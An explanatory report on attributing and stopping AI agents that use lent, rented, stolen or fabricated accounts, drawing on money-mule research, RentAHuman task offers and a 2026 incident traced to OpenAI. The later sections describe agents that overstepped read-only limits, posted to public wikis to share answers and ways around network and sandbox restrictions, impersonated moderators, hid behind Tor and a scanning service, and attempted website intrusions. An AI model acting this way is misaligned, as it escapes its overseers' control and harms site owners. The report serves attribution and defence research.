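# Tracing and Stopping AI Agents That Act Through Other People's Accounts

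## What does it mean for an AI agent to act through someone else's account?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, websites and accounts. If someone wants to sell headphones, a chatbot can write advice, while an agent can write the listing, post it, answer buyers and lower the price when nothing sells. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives a similar example from finance, in which a language model can describe an investment strategy but an agent can place the trades. The core of an agent is an ordinary general-purpose AI model. Extra code, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding, connects the model to tools so that it can plan, remember details and act with much less human oversight.

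Most of what an agent might change online requires a login. A marketplace lets only registered sellers list goods. A company that sells data or computing gives each customer a key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with every request so that the company knows whom to bill. Many services text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and buying anything requires a card or bank account. Companies issue these accounts, keys, phone numbers and cards to people and organisations. An agent has no passport or address, so it uses whatever credentials somebody gives it or takes for it. Each new account expands the agent's "action space", the term *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

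Problems arise when an account holder, an agent's operator and its principal are not the same. The account holder is the person or organisation whose name is on the account. The operator sets up and runs the agent. The principal is whoever the agent is working for, often but not always the operator. Login systems mostly record the account holder. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a 2025 workshop where lawyers, technologists and former officials observed that authentication and logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action. They warned of a growing "traceability crisis".

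A platform may not notice that an agent is present. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven publish stable browser labels and network addresses that a website could check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically so that a site could verify where they came from. The index relied on documentation as of the end of 2025 and did not test the agents' behaviour. It covers well-known commercial products, and an operator with something to hide has less reason to disclose an agent.

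### Five ways an agent comes to use an account

In the simplest case, the account holder and the platform both allow the agent to use the account. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, businesses that sell on its site may use agents only if the agents identify themselves as automated systems, follow an Agent Policy and stop if Amazon tells them to.

Sometimes an account holder allows an agent to use their account but the platform objects. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the Assistant in its Comet browser, which shops inside customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. A district court barred the Assistant in March 2026, and on August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Cooley's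 *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Amazon's servers therefore exchange traffic only with the customer's machine. On that basis, the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

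That ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction under two anti-hacking laws and leaves contract and tort claims open. The court also acknowledged that a case might come out differently if the agent were more autonomous or its maker's servers contacted the website directly. Amazon may still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service, as eBay does. Value Added Resource reports in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* that eBay's user agreement now forbids "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by language models without eBay's prior express permission. Tracing is fairly easy in these disputes, because the account leads to the customer who asked for the purchase.

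Renting out an account breaks that connection. The account holder becomes an account lender, giving an operator the login for a fee, and the agent then works for the operator or the operator's client. The lender has consented to the use of the account but may know nothing about what the operator does with it. Lending an account to a friend for free raises the same problem. Platforms generally try to prevent renting. Amazon's seller agreement already barred sellers from transferring the agreement without written consent. A tighter version, in force from August 24, 2026, expressly bars them from transferring their "rights or obligations" under it, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Updates Seller Agreement to Block Account Transfers and Revenue Pledging*.

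When an agent uses a stolen account, the holder has not consented to any of its actions and may first hear of the agent from an angry stranger or the police. Thieves can take over an existing account or open a new one with a real person's stolen details. In the second case, the supposed holder never had an account.

The remaining possibility is an account under an invented identity, where an investigator who traces the account to its holder finds nobody to question. FDIC OIG's *Public Service Alert*, a warning from the inspector general of the agency that insures US bank deposits, lists "synthetic, stolen or fictitious identities" among the means criminals use to open bank accounts. A synthetic identity mixes real details with made-up ones.

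An account can move from one case to another. For example, if an operator who rents a login changes the password and stops paying, the lender becomes a victim of theft, but the account may look the same to the platform.

### The chain from a visible action to an operator

Attribution means establishing which agent acted, through whose account, and for whom. It takes several links, and different parties hold the records for each.

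| Link | Record that could support it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible action to account | Logs of listings, messages, payments and logins | The platform |
| Account to account holder | Identity documents and checks from sign-up | The platform or bank, or a firm it hired to do the checks |
| Account holder to operator | Rent payments, chat messages, device and network records | The holder, a payment company, a chat service, partly the platform |
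| Operator to agent instance (the particular running copy) | Agent configuration, logs of its steps, bills for servers | The operator, sometimes a hosting company |
| Agent instance to model provider | Account-linked logs of calls to the model | The company that hosts the model, or a reseller |

Renting an account weakens the third link, between holder and operator. That link needs no evidence when they are the same person, but when they are strangers, the only evidence may be a few messages and a payment that the platform never sees.

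Investigators can also start from the service where the agent acted, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as split between that service and the model provider. The service sees what the agent did, which accounts it used and where the traffic came from, but cannot tell which company's model was running. The model provider may keep a log of each call with its input, output, time, session and customer account, but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. Neither party alone can connect the action to the customer. The paper accepts that ordinary investigation, using platform records, financial trails and legal process, is enough for a single incident, and that human attackers create the same difficulty. Its concern is that one operator can run many agents at once, and every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

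There are also gaps at the provider's end. If the operator bought access through a reseller, the provider's log may name only the reseller. There may also be no provider's log to search, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, point out that anyone can then run or modify such a model without the original developer's oversight. Chocron and colleagues' method does not cover agents that run entirely on the operator's own infrastructure.

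Even a complete trace from an action to a person can identify the wrong person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on China's national system for identifying agents, reduces the problem to two links, from action to agent and from agent to a legal principal. It warns that a "definite" principal is not necessarily the "responsible" one, since the second link may lead to a "straw principal", a real, verified legal person who is not the one actually behind the agent. Someone who lends out their account fits that description well.

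A victim might want containment and liability as well as attribution. Containment means stopping the agent from doing further harm, including through new accounts. Liability means that somebody has to pay for the harm or face punishment under the law. Each can happen without the others. In 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained an intrusion by autonomous agents before it knew whose they were. Chocron and colleagues recount that it found out only when its investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI, which had been running the agents in an evaluation. Amazon knew which company had built the Assistant but still could not keep it out. In September 2026, as MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the appeals court turned down another request from Amazon and left its August ruling in place. The clearest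 examples of liability without full attribution come from banking.

### How a money mule works

A money mule is a person whose account receives and passes on criminal money, knowingly or not. Banks have long dealt with the practice. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, reported in *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) that 25 firms removed 194,084 money mules from their books between January 2022 and September 2023.

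Suppose a retired man gets a call from someone posing as his bank, who persuades him to move £6,000 to a "safe" account. The account belongs to a student who answered an advertisement for remote work as a payments processor. Her supposed employer is a recruiter, the person who finds and directs mules. The recruiter tells her by message to keep £300 and send £5,700 to a second account. Its holder, who knows the money comes from crime, buys cryptocurrency with it and sends that to an address the recruiter supplies. All of this can happen within minutes.

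The student is a first-generation mule because she receives money directly from the victim. The second account holder is a second-generation mule. Passing money through several accounts to hide where it came from is called layering, and each bank sees only part of it. The victim's bank sees a payment that its customer approved. The student's bank sees money arrive and leave quickly. The next bank sees a transfer from a student with a real name and no criminal past. The recruiter appears only in the messages on two phones, not in any of the banks' records.

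Both banks may have done their checks properly. Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of checking who a customer is before and during service. In the UK it can include proof of identity and address and a note of expected income, which the bank can compare with later deposits. The student's documents are genuine and establish whose account it is, but they cannot show who is telling her what to do with it. The FCA found that some firms could not easily produce a customer's documents because they had archived them or because a third party had carried out the check. Firms also struggled to prove whether a customer had taken part willingly.

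The student, however, is easy to find and can be made to pay. FDIC OIG warns that mules in the United States can be prosecuted, held personally liable for victims' losses and cut off from their bank accounts. The victim may recover some money from her even while the recruiter remains unknown.

An account lender's role is roughly the student's, and an agent operator's is roughly the recruiter's. The comparison is imperfect. Investigators can follow money backwards from one bank to the next because each transfer arrives with a record of the account that sent it, but an agent that logs in with a valid password brings no such record of who sent it. The student also had several chances to become suspicious because she had to carry out each transfer herself, whereas someone who rents out a login can hand it over once and never check how it is used.

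### An invented example: the rented seller account

This case is invented, though each part of it is ordinary. A woman who used to sell second-hand electronics on an online marketplace still has her seller account, with good reviews and a verified identity. A stranger in a chat group offers her $50 a month for the login, telling her that he refurbishes headphones and cannot get his own account. She agrees, not knowing that an AI agent will run the shop.

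The stranger is the operator. He buys access to a commercial AI model from a reseller, who buys usage in bulk from the model provider and sells it in small amounts. The agent writes listings, answers questions politely at any hour and posts false tracking numbers. In the first month, 40 buyers pay $90 each for headphones that do not exist, $3,600 in total. The marketplace pays the money into a money mule's bank account.

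The marketplace can immediately match complaints to the account and to the lender's real name and address in its sign-up records. The lender can offer only a chat nickname and one $50 payment. The model provider may have logs of the messages the agent drafted to buyers, but they are filed under the reseller's account with the traffic of its other customers. The reseller may have an email address for the operator, or no record at all. The marketplace does not know which provider to ask, and the provider has received no complaint.

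Closing the account would stop sales through it, but the operator would still have the agent and the model access, and could buy another login for $50.

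## Who lends, rents or loses the accounts that agents use?

The seller in the invented example believed a story about refurbished headphones. If police traced the fraud to her address, much would depend on how far she had believed it. Investigators have asked the same question about money mules for years. *Money Mules*, a guide from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), divides them into three groups: unwitting, witting and complicit.

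### What money mules know, gain and risk

An unwitting mule does not know a crime is involved and may believe she is helping a romantic partner or a real employer. A witting mule has seen warning signs, perhaps because bank staff pointed them out, but carries on. "Wilfully blind" is a clearer name for this group. IC3 notes that its members generally start out unwitting. A complicit mule knows the work is criminal and may advertise his services, recruit other people and open accounts at several banks to receive criminal money.

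Money mules earn little. Kingston, Cooper and colleagues interviewed six former mules in the UK and found that they received £25 to £250 per transaction, if they were paid at all. One of the six, Adam, lived in a damp caravan and needed about £500 for his car. He answered a social media post about making money quickly and shared his screen with a stranger, who helped him take out a loan and then moved the money out of his reach. When Adam disputed the payments, the man said he knew where Adam lived.

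Besides the closed accounts and prosecution described earlier, mules risk a damaged credit record. In a 2021 notice, IC3 warned of prison, fines or community service "even if unwitting". The notice is meant to deter people, though, and wire fraud, one of the charges it lists, requires proof of intent. For Kingston and colleagues' study, the credit-data company Experian analysed records of 72,000 identified mules. Almost two thirds had incomes below £22,000 a year, and 15% had no active current account, though the data do not show how many lost theirs because of muling.

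Real people can be hard to sort into the three groups. Simon, who was 17, registered a company, opened a business account for it and sold the login details to a contact he had met through a friend. He did this deliberately, but told the interviewers that he had not really considered the repercussions. Kingston and colleagues doubt that he or most of the other interviewees understood what they had joined. Their evidence comes from only six interviews, though, and former mules have good reason to play down what they knew.

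Recruiters often worked through friends, so the offer came from someone the mule already trusted. Students also seem to overrate their caution. In a university exercise that Kingston and colleagues describe, 95% of students said they would refuse an approach from a social media contact, yet 20 of 30 submitted their details in a mock recruitment.

All of these people handed over their own accounts, which are called recruited accounts. Compromised accounts are ones that thieves take over, and fabricated accounts are ones that thieves open with stolen or invented details. UK fraud records show fewer cases of misuse by genuine holders than of identity fraud. *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, an announcement from Cifas, which runs the National Fraud Database, reports nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026. Money muling cases rose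 69% on a year earlier, to more than 13,000. Muling made up 30% of the cases in which genuine holders misused their own accounts, which implies about 43,000 such cases, or one for every three identity frauds. Part of the rise in muling may come from better labelling, because Cifas had only recently given mules their own filing category, under which its members recorded over 22,000 cases in 2025.

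### Matching mules with account lenders

Each kind of mule has a rough counterpart among the people whose accounts agents use. The table lists these counterparts, some of which may be uncommon.

| Mule or bank account | What the holder knows | What the holder gains and risks | Counterpart in agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting mule | Believes a false story about love or work | A small cut at best; debt, a closed account, possible prosecution | Someone lends a login to a friend who seems to need it for ordinary work |
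| Wilfully blind mule | Has seen warning signs and carries on | A fee per transfer; the same losses, with a weaker excuse | Someone rents out a seller or courier account and avoids asking who uses it |
| Complicit mule | Knows the money is criminal | Repeated fees; prison, threats from recruiters | Someone opens accounts in order to rent them to agent operators |
| Holder of a compromised account | Nothing, until the harm surfaces | No gain; lost money and early suspicion | Someone whose password or key an operator has stolen |
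| Fabricated account | No holder exists, or the named person has never heard of the account | No gain; trouble for anyone whose details the thief used | A batch of accounts under made-up names |

In a simple rental, the operator recruits the account holder himself, as in the headphone example. In a larger market, a broker collects accounts from many holders and supplies them to operators, so the operator and the holder may never speak.

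The comparison with mules is weakest when it comes to copying, because one careless lender can enable far more activity than one careless mule. A bank account can take in only so much money before it reaches its limits or the bank becomes suspicious, and a courier can make only so many deliveries in a day. But a password or key is just text, so its holder can rent it to ten operators on the same day, and each of them can run as many copies of an agent on it as the service allows. The same is true of keys to paid AI models, including resold ones. The next section describes agents that reused keys other people had left exposed.

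An agent also doesn't have to move money through a borrowed account. It can use the account to post reviews, message strangers or collect data, and the lender's rent may arrive through an unrelated payment app. A money mule's bank, by contrast, can at least watch for sums that arrive and leave within minutes.

The lender may also never learn that the user is software. A mule who forwards money knows that money is moving, even if she is wrong about why, but someone who rents out a freelance account probably pictures one other person doing the work. The account's owner may admit to sharing it and still have no idea how much is happening in her name. IC3 sorts people into three groups by what they knew about the crime, which leaves no obvious place for someone who knew she was breaking a platform's rules but thought a person was using her account.

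The student in the last section had to make each transfer herself, but not every mule does. Simon sold his account outright, and the buyers moved the money.

Mules matter to fraud partly because they are scarce. Kingston and colleagues return to Florêncio and Herley's 2010 argument that criminals had trouble getting money out of compromised accounts because they lacked mules to receive it. A modest fall in stolen logins would therefore have little effect on fraud, but making mules harder to recruit would reduce it. If agent operators also depend on a scarce supply of accounts, lenders and brokers would be good targets for intervention. Whether they do depends on how much an agent can do without a borrowed account and on what such accounts cost.

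### Why an agent might need someone else's account

In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who called themselves autonomous AI agents, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender said it had received a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it had three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

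The sender wrote, "Identity verification blocked me zero times in twenty hours." Other barriers stopped the agent before anyone asked who it was. Sign-up puzzles meant to keep out bots blocked it from several sites, and other sites refused traffic from its data centre. A discussion site deleted one of its posts because the account was less than seven days old. Payment services and freelance marketplaces could not have paid out before the deadline. A task market built for AI agents let it in without checking its identity, but the only task that would pay out quickly enough required a stake of $13.27, more than the agent had.

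An established account would have removed at least two of these obstacles, because its holder has already passed the sign-up checks and the account is no longer new. The rule against borrowing the operator's identity prevented this. An operator without such a rule could give the agent his own login, and one who wants to stay hidden has a reason to rent someone else's. This is an inference from the list of obstacles, and the emails do not mention anyone renting an account.

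What the agent said about itself is also unverified. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. Even if every detail is true, this was a single run, and the 24-hour deadline made slow payments a bigger obstacle than they would be for an operator with more time.

The second email describes a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required an application, eight included instructions that a language model might follow, which would reveal that the applicant was not human. If more sites do this, agents will find it harder to open new accounts, and existing accounts will become more valuable.

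### What rented and ready-made accounts cost

People were sharing work accounts long before AI agents could use them, and not always for money. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), a study of workers on online platforms, describes a man whose friend in the United States helped him open an account. The friend supplied his phone number and bank details and "became the face of the profile", while the man did all the work. Other workers used an adult's identity card to get past a minimum age. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a gig-work specialist says that some couriers and drivers, especially undocumented migrants, get accounts from friends for free. A platform that treats all account sharing as criminal will catch many people like these.

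Paid rental is also common, if a survey by TransUnion, which sells identity checks, is right. In *Nearly One in Three Millennial and Gen Z Gig Workers Rent Their...* (2026), 25% of gig workers said they had rented out an account and 20% said they had sold one. The share who said they had rented one out was 31% among Gen Z and millennial workers and 7% among baby boomers. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions.

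Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* describes 80 Facebook groups, found in early 2025, that traded in driver and courier accounts and had a combined membership of more than 800,000. One seller offered a DoorDash account for $430 and an Uber driver account for $350, or either one for $115 per 30 days. Another charged $85 a week for an Uber account and stressed that every account was "registered in the name of a real person". A single administrator ran at least 25 of the groups, which looks more like a broker's business than a person renting out a spare account. By April 1, 2025, nine of the 80 groups had disappeared.

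Those figures are uncertain because the same person can join many groups, and Tech Transparency Project did not contact any sellers, so it could not establish how many of the accounts existed. Uber said it bans account holders it catches sharing their accounts.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters did contact sellers while looking into accounts on Outlier, a company owned by Scale AI that pays people to train AI models. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through an account that appears to belong to someone in Spain. A reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome and heard from a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in Bartolome's name. The man said he obtained ten false accounts a day. The reporter broke off contact when Outlier asked for photo identification.

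Bartolome then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. He paid the first two sums but never received a login. Under another alias, a reporter offered to let other people work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. One person who replied said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. Another claimed to run a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Someone in India offered access to an account there for $25.

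AlgorithmWatch described a market of account holders, brokers and hired workers, many of whom lied to their customers. Outlier replied that it requires every contributor to pass an identity check and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. The investigation found people, not agents, doing the work. But an operator whose agent could do the same tasks would need the same European or American accounts, and could keep the hired worker's share of the earnings. Prosecutors have already encountered a different kind of customer, North Korean IT workers who rented Americans' identities.

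Fabricated accounts cost much less where a platform asks only for a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what vendors charge to supply a phone number and the code that a platform texts to it. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers are subject to photo-ID rules. Across countries, verification averaged $0.12 for an Amazon account and $1.02 for a WhatsApp account. When the researchers tried the service for US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time.

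An asking price of $350 for an Uber driver account is thousands of times the price of a text-message code. The buyer gets past a licence check, proof of residence and insurance, and often gets an account with some history. A new account with a verified phone number may be enough for posting comments but not for a job that requires a checked identity. Florêncio and Herley's bottleneck argument therefore applies only to some platforms. Stopping lenders would achieve little where a phone number is enough, because an operator can replace a closed account for very little money. On platforms that check identity documents, operators have more need of real people willing to lend their names.

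### Task offers on RentAHuman

An agent might also hire those people itself. In February 2026 the software developer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can search profiles of people, offer them tasks and pay them. Humans write requests there too, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. By July more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own figure, cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*.

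For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 task offers publicly visible on the site on February 20. A label on each offer showed how the poster had connected. Software had posted 52 of them with an access key (an API key), and another 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. These two programmatic channels accounted for 99 offers, or 32.7%. The other 204 came through the ordinary website.

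A programmatic channel does not prove that an autonomous agent made the offer. A person can write a short script that posts with an API key, or use a Model Context Protocol connection and approve every step. But an agent that controls a browser looks like an ordinary website user. The 32.7% is therefore a minimum for automated posting, and it does not show how many offers an AI agent decided to make. Mehta and Deshkumar found other signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is good evidence of software, but not of an AI agent in particular, because a simple script can post just as quickly.

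Workers had even less information about who had posted an offer. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 offers, including every offer that came through a programmatic channel.

Two coders then independently read all 303 offers and marked those that looked relevant to security. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They sorted the marked offers into six classes of abuse with a kappa of 0.81.

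| Class | Example | Offers | Median price per worker | Most places on one offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | Creating new email and phone accounts | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Identity proxy | Appearing in job interviews under someone else's profile | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Reconnaissance and verification | Phoning an institution to confirm its opening hours | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Social media manipulation | Following an account for pay | 5 | $1 | 500 |
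| Help with one-time login codes | Assistance with a code | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | Registering at a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link | 5 | $4 | 50 |

The abstract's median price for this abuse, $25 per worker, is actually the median for all offers on the site except two joke entries. The classes add up to 35 offers, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 offers as abuse in the same study's test of screening rules and do not explain the difference.

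A high kappa means that the coders applied their definition consistently, but the definition was broad. Seven offers in the reconnaissance class asked people to phone a public library. Both coders also marked an offer to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. These offers contain no evidence of a larger harmful plan, though each might be part of one. For example, the lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary imagines an agent tracking someone by splitting the job into harmless-looking errands, so that no worker sees the purpose.

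The offers closest to account lending are in the first two classes. One paid $15 for a new email account registered with a phone service, and 87 people applied. Another offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform and received 35 applications. A third was for someone to represent a software engineer's profile in interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". The $15 email offer and the interview offer both came through the ordinary website, so the study's most detailed examples of this trade are not evidence that AI agents did the recruiting.

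It is also unclear how many people did the work. Almost none of the 12,049 places on the 303 offers showed as filled. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Some workers may therefore do such tasks without being paid.

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven screening rules based on features such as requests to create accounts, shared login details, contact outside the site, and many openings at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers (17.2%). The coders had marked 51 of those as abuse, leaving one false positive.

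This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the offers, then tested them on the same offers. The rules only had to describe cases the researchers had already seen. They argue that this order prevented circularity. It mostly kept the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels could still influence the rules. The exceptions were two borderline offers that the rules caught and the coders then re-examined and counted as abuse. The researchers also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false positives. To find out how well the rules work, someone would need to run them on new offers, preferably after posters have had a chance to change their wording.

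A later study suggests that keyword rules can miss a lot. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task offers from May 31, 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Two coders read every offer, and a third person settled disagreements. In 190 offers (24.4%), workers had to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account, and 241 (30.9%) required some proof of identity. A separate set of keyword rules correctly identified only 25 of those 241. These rules had a different purpose from Mehta and Deshkumar's, since a request for identity can be innocent, but they were tested against human judgements that had not been used to write them.

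By May the site was labelling some posters as agents or bots. YeckehZaare counted 72 offers from these posters, under only 20 names. YeckehZaare warns that the labels, which users or the platform assign, do not prove that an AI acted independently.

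## How were the agent swarms of 2026 traced to their developer?

RentAHuman's agent labels were weak evidence of who was behind an offer. Researchers had the same problem on a larger scale later in 2026, when they found thousands of messages that AI agents had left for one another on an old German wiki. Some of the agents had signed with names that pointed to OpenAI, but anyone could have used those names.

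The wiki lets visitors edit under any name, so the agents did not act through a lent or stolen account. The researchers still had only public traces to work from. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, so this is a rare case where the clues can be compared with a known answer.

### A message board on a German wiki

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the evidence on September 4. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by a swarm, meaning many agents that run at the same time and exchange information. Most of the posts were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old site for software developers that had been edited 20 times in the previous decade. Press counts range from more than 15,000 edits in Fortune (2026) to roughly 17,000 posts in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after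 agents took over a wiki*. The counts may differ because some include the agents' posts on other wikis.

The agents were answering timed series of questions, usually five at a time, by looking up facts online. In one series they had almost 16 minutes for the first question and about a minute for later ones. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not post to it. They found a way to post anyway, and used DSE wiki to swap answers and share ways around their restrictions. Their first successful post there was on May 24. Activity jumped on June 16. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, by the software developer Willison (2026), puts the total for the following week at about 13,000 edits.

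A moderator had noticed the posts on June 2 and deleted them as spam, but three months passed before anyone publicly connected them with an AI company. The researchers started without a suspect site. According to Willison, they asked an AI model which types of old website software might let an agent with read-only access leave messages, then searched for sites running that software. They could rebuild most of the deleted pages because the wiki keeps a history of all but the shortest edits.

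### What each clue was worth

The agents used more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". These names led the researchers to suspect OpenAI, but they are weak proof, because a prankster could easily have used them and an AI model can be wrong about who made it. Von Arx and her co-authors also found the agents impersonating the wiki's moderators, which shows that they were willing to sign as somebody else.

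The content of the posts is better evidence of who the operator was. The posts were full of partial answers to narrow questions about wages and education, with notes on how many seconds remained, which looks more like a company training or testing an AI model than a spammer advertising something. Someone could easily have fabricated such posts with their own model, though it is hard to see why they would post them for weeks on a site that almost nobody read. The content doesn't single out OpenAI, because other developers also train and test agents. However, one agent posted a trick for getting around what the researchers took to be OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that the trick had worked. Only someone inside OpenAI, such as an engineer, could check that exchange.

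About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet, belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. An address is harder to fake than a name because the website sends its reply to the address that made the request. But Azure rents computers to many customers, and anyone who wanted to look like OpenAI could get a real Azure address by renting one. The addresses were therefore consistent with OpenAI, but also with many other Azure customers. The remaining 1.5% amounts to about 250 edits. The researchers saw the agents use two other cloud companies as well as Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses.

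Collusion.wiki also charts OpenAI's traffic to the wiki alongside the agents' edits. That traffic can include requests from OpenAI's page-fetching tool, which loads a page when a ChatGPT user asks for it. The AI Agent Index records that OpenAI identifies its requests with a text label and a published range of addresses. Any program can copy the label, but the addresses are much harder to imitate. Even a genuine request from the tool shows only that somebody used ChatGPT to open the page. That could have been an agent inside OpenAI, a paying customer or a curious stranger.

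Visits from OpenAI's staff are better evidence. The wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, and addresses that the researchers connected with OpenAI first appeared on June 21. The agents abruptly stopped on June 22, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visited on June 26, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity that the researchers attribute to individuals at the company.

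An outsider cannot easily cause visits from a company's own network, except perhaps by sending its staff a link. But the visits alone do not show that the agents were OpenAI's, because any company would want to look at thousands of strange posts carrying its name. The halt a day later is stronger evidence, because if OpenAI's staff saw the wiki and the posts then stopped, the most likely explanation is that someone at OpenAI could switch the agents off.

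The halt has other possible explanations. The agents' run might have ended that day, or the moderator's deletions might have driven them away. An impostor could have watched the public visitor log and stopped when OpenAI's addresses appeared, though that seems far-fetched. Agents also posted again on July 1 and 2, on a different topic, so the halt was incomplete.

Anyone trying to frame OpenAI would probably use both its name and Azure addresses, so finding both is little more evidence than finding one. The visits and the halt are stronger evidence because they depended on people an impostor would not have controlled.

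On September 5, OpenAI said its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) reports that the company also promised a framework for disclosing such events. Because of the confirmation, tracing the agents to OpenAI no longer depends on the names and addresses. It also makes it more likely that OpenAI's staff caused the halt, but does not by itself show that they did.

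It also left the date of discovery unclear. Willison quotes earlier reporting, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". The visitor log suggests that somebody at the company saw the wiki in June.

The purpose of the agents' work was harder to establish from outside. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the work as probably a test of hacking ability. Von Arx and her co-authors, who had read the posts closely, concluded that it was a web-lookup task but could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested.

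### Following the agents to other websites

Once the wiki data was public, other people began searching for the same agents elsewhere. According to Reuters, they looked for strings of text that appeared on the German wiki and another site at around the same time, identical or similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some also found Azure addresses. Their counts of affected sites differed, and Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to counted more than ten.

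*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 messages about the Iowa task on simple text-sharing sites, and nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the work had not been independently confirmed.

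A long, meaningless string that appears on two sites within the same hour is good evidence that the same group of agents wrote on both. A shared question is weaker evidence, because two developers might use the same test questions. Either match only links the sites to each other, so the investigator needs other evidence to identify the company. In this case that evidence came from the German wiki, and a match to it became stronger evidence of the company's involvement once OpenAI confirmed that the agents there were its own.

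The largest set of additional evidence came from urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address on a user's behalf and records what it finds. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and elsewhere found about 30,000 scans there that may have come from agents. The agents used the service to reach websites they could not reach directly. A website's log of such a visit would point to urlquery.net rather than to the agents, but urlquery.net published many of its scans, so outsiders could search them.

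*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports three attempted intrusions in those records. The agents had apparently been looking for ordinary statistics, and they tried to exploit the websites when normal requests failed.

| Target | Date of the attempt | Did the researchers tie it directly to the wiki swarm? |
|---|---|---|
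| University of New Mexico's digital library | May 25–26 | No |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | May 28 | Yes |
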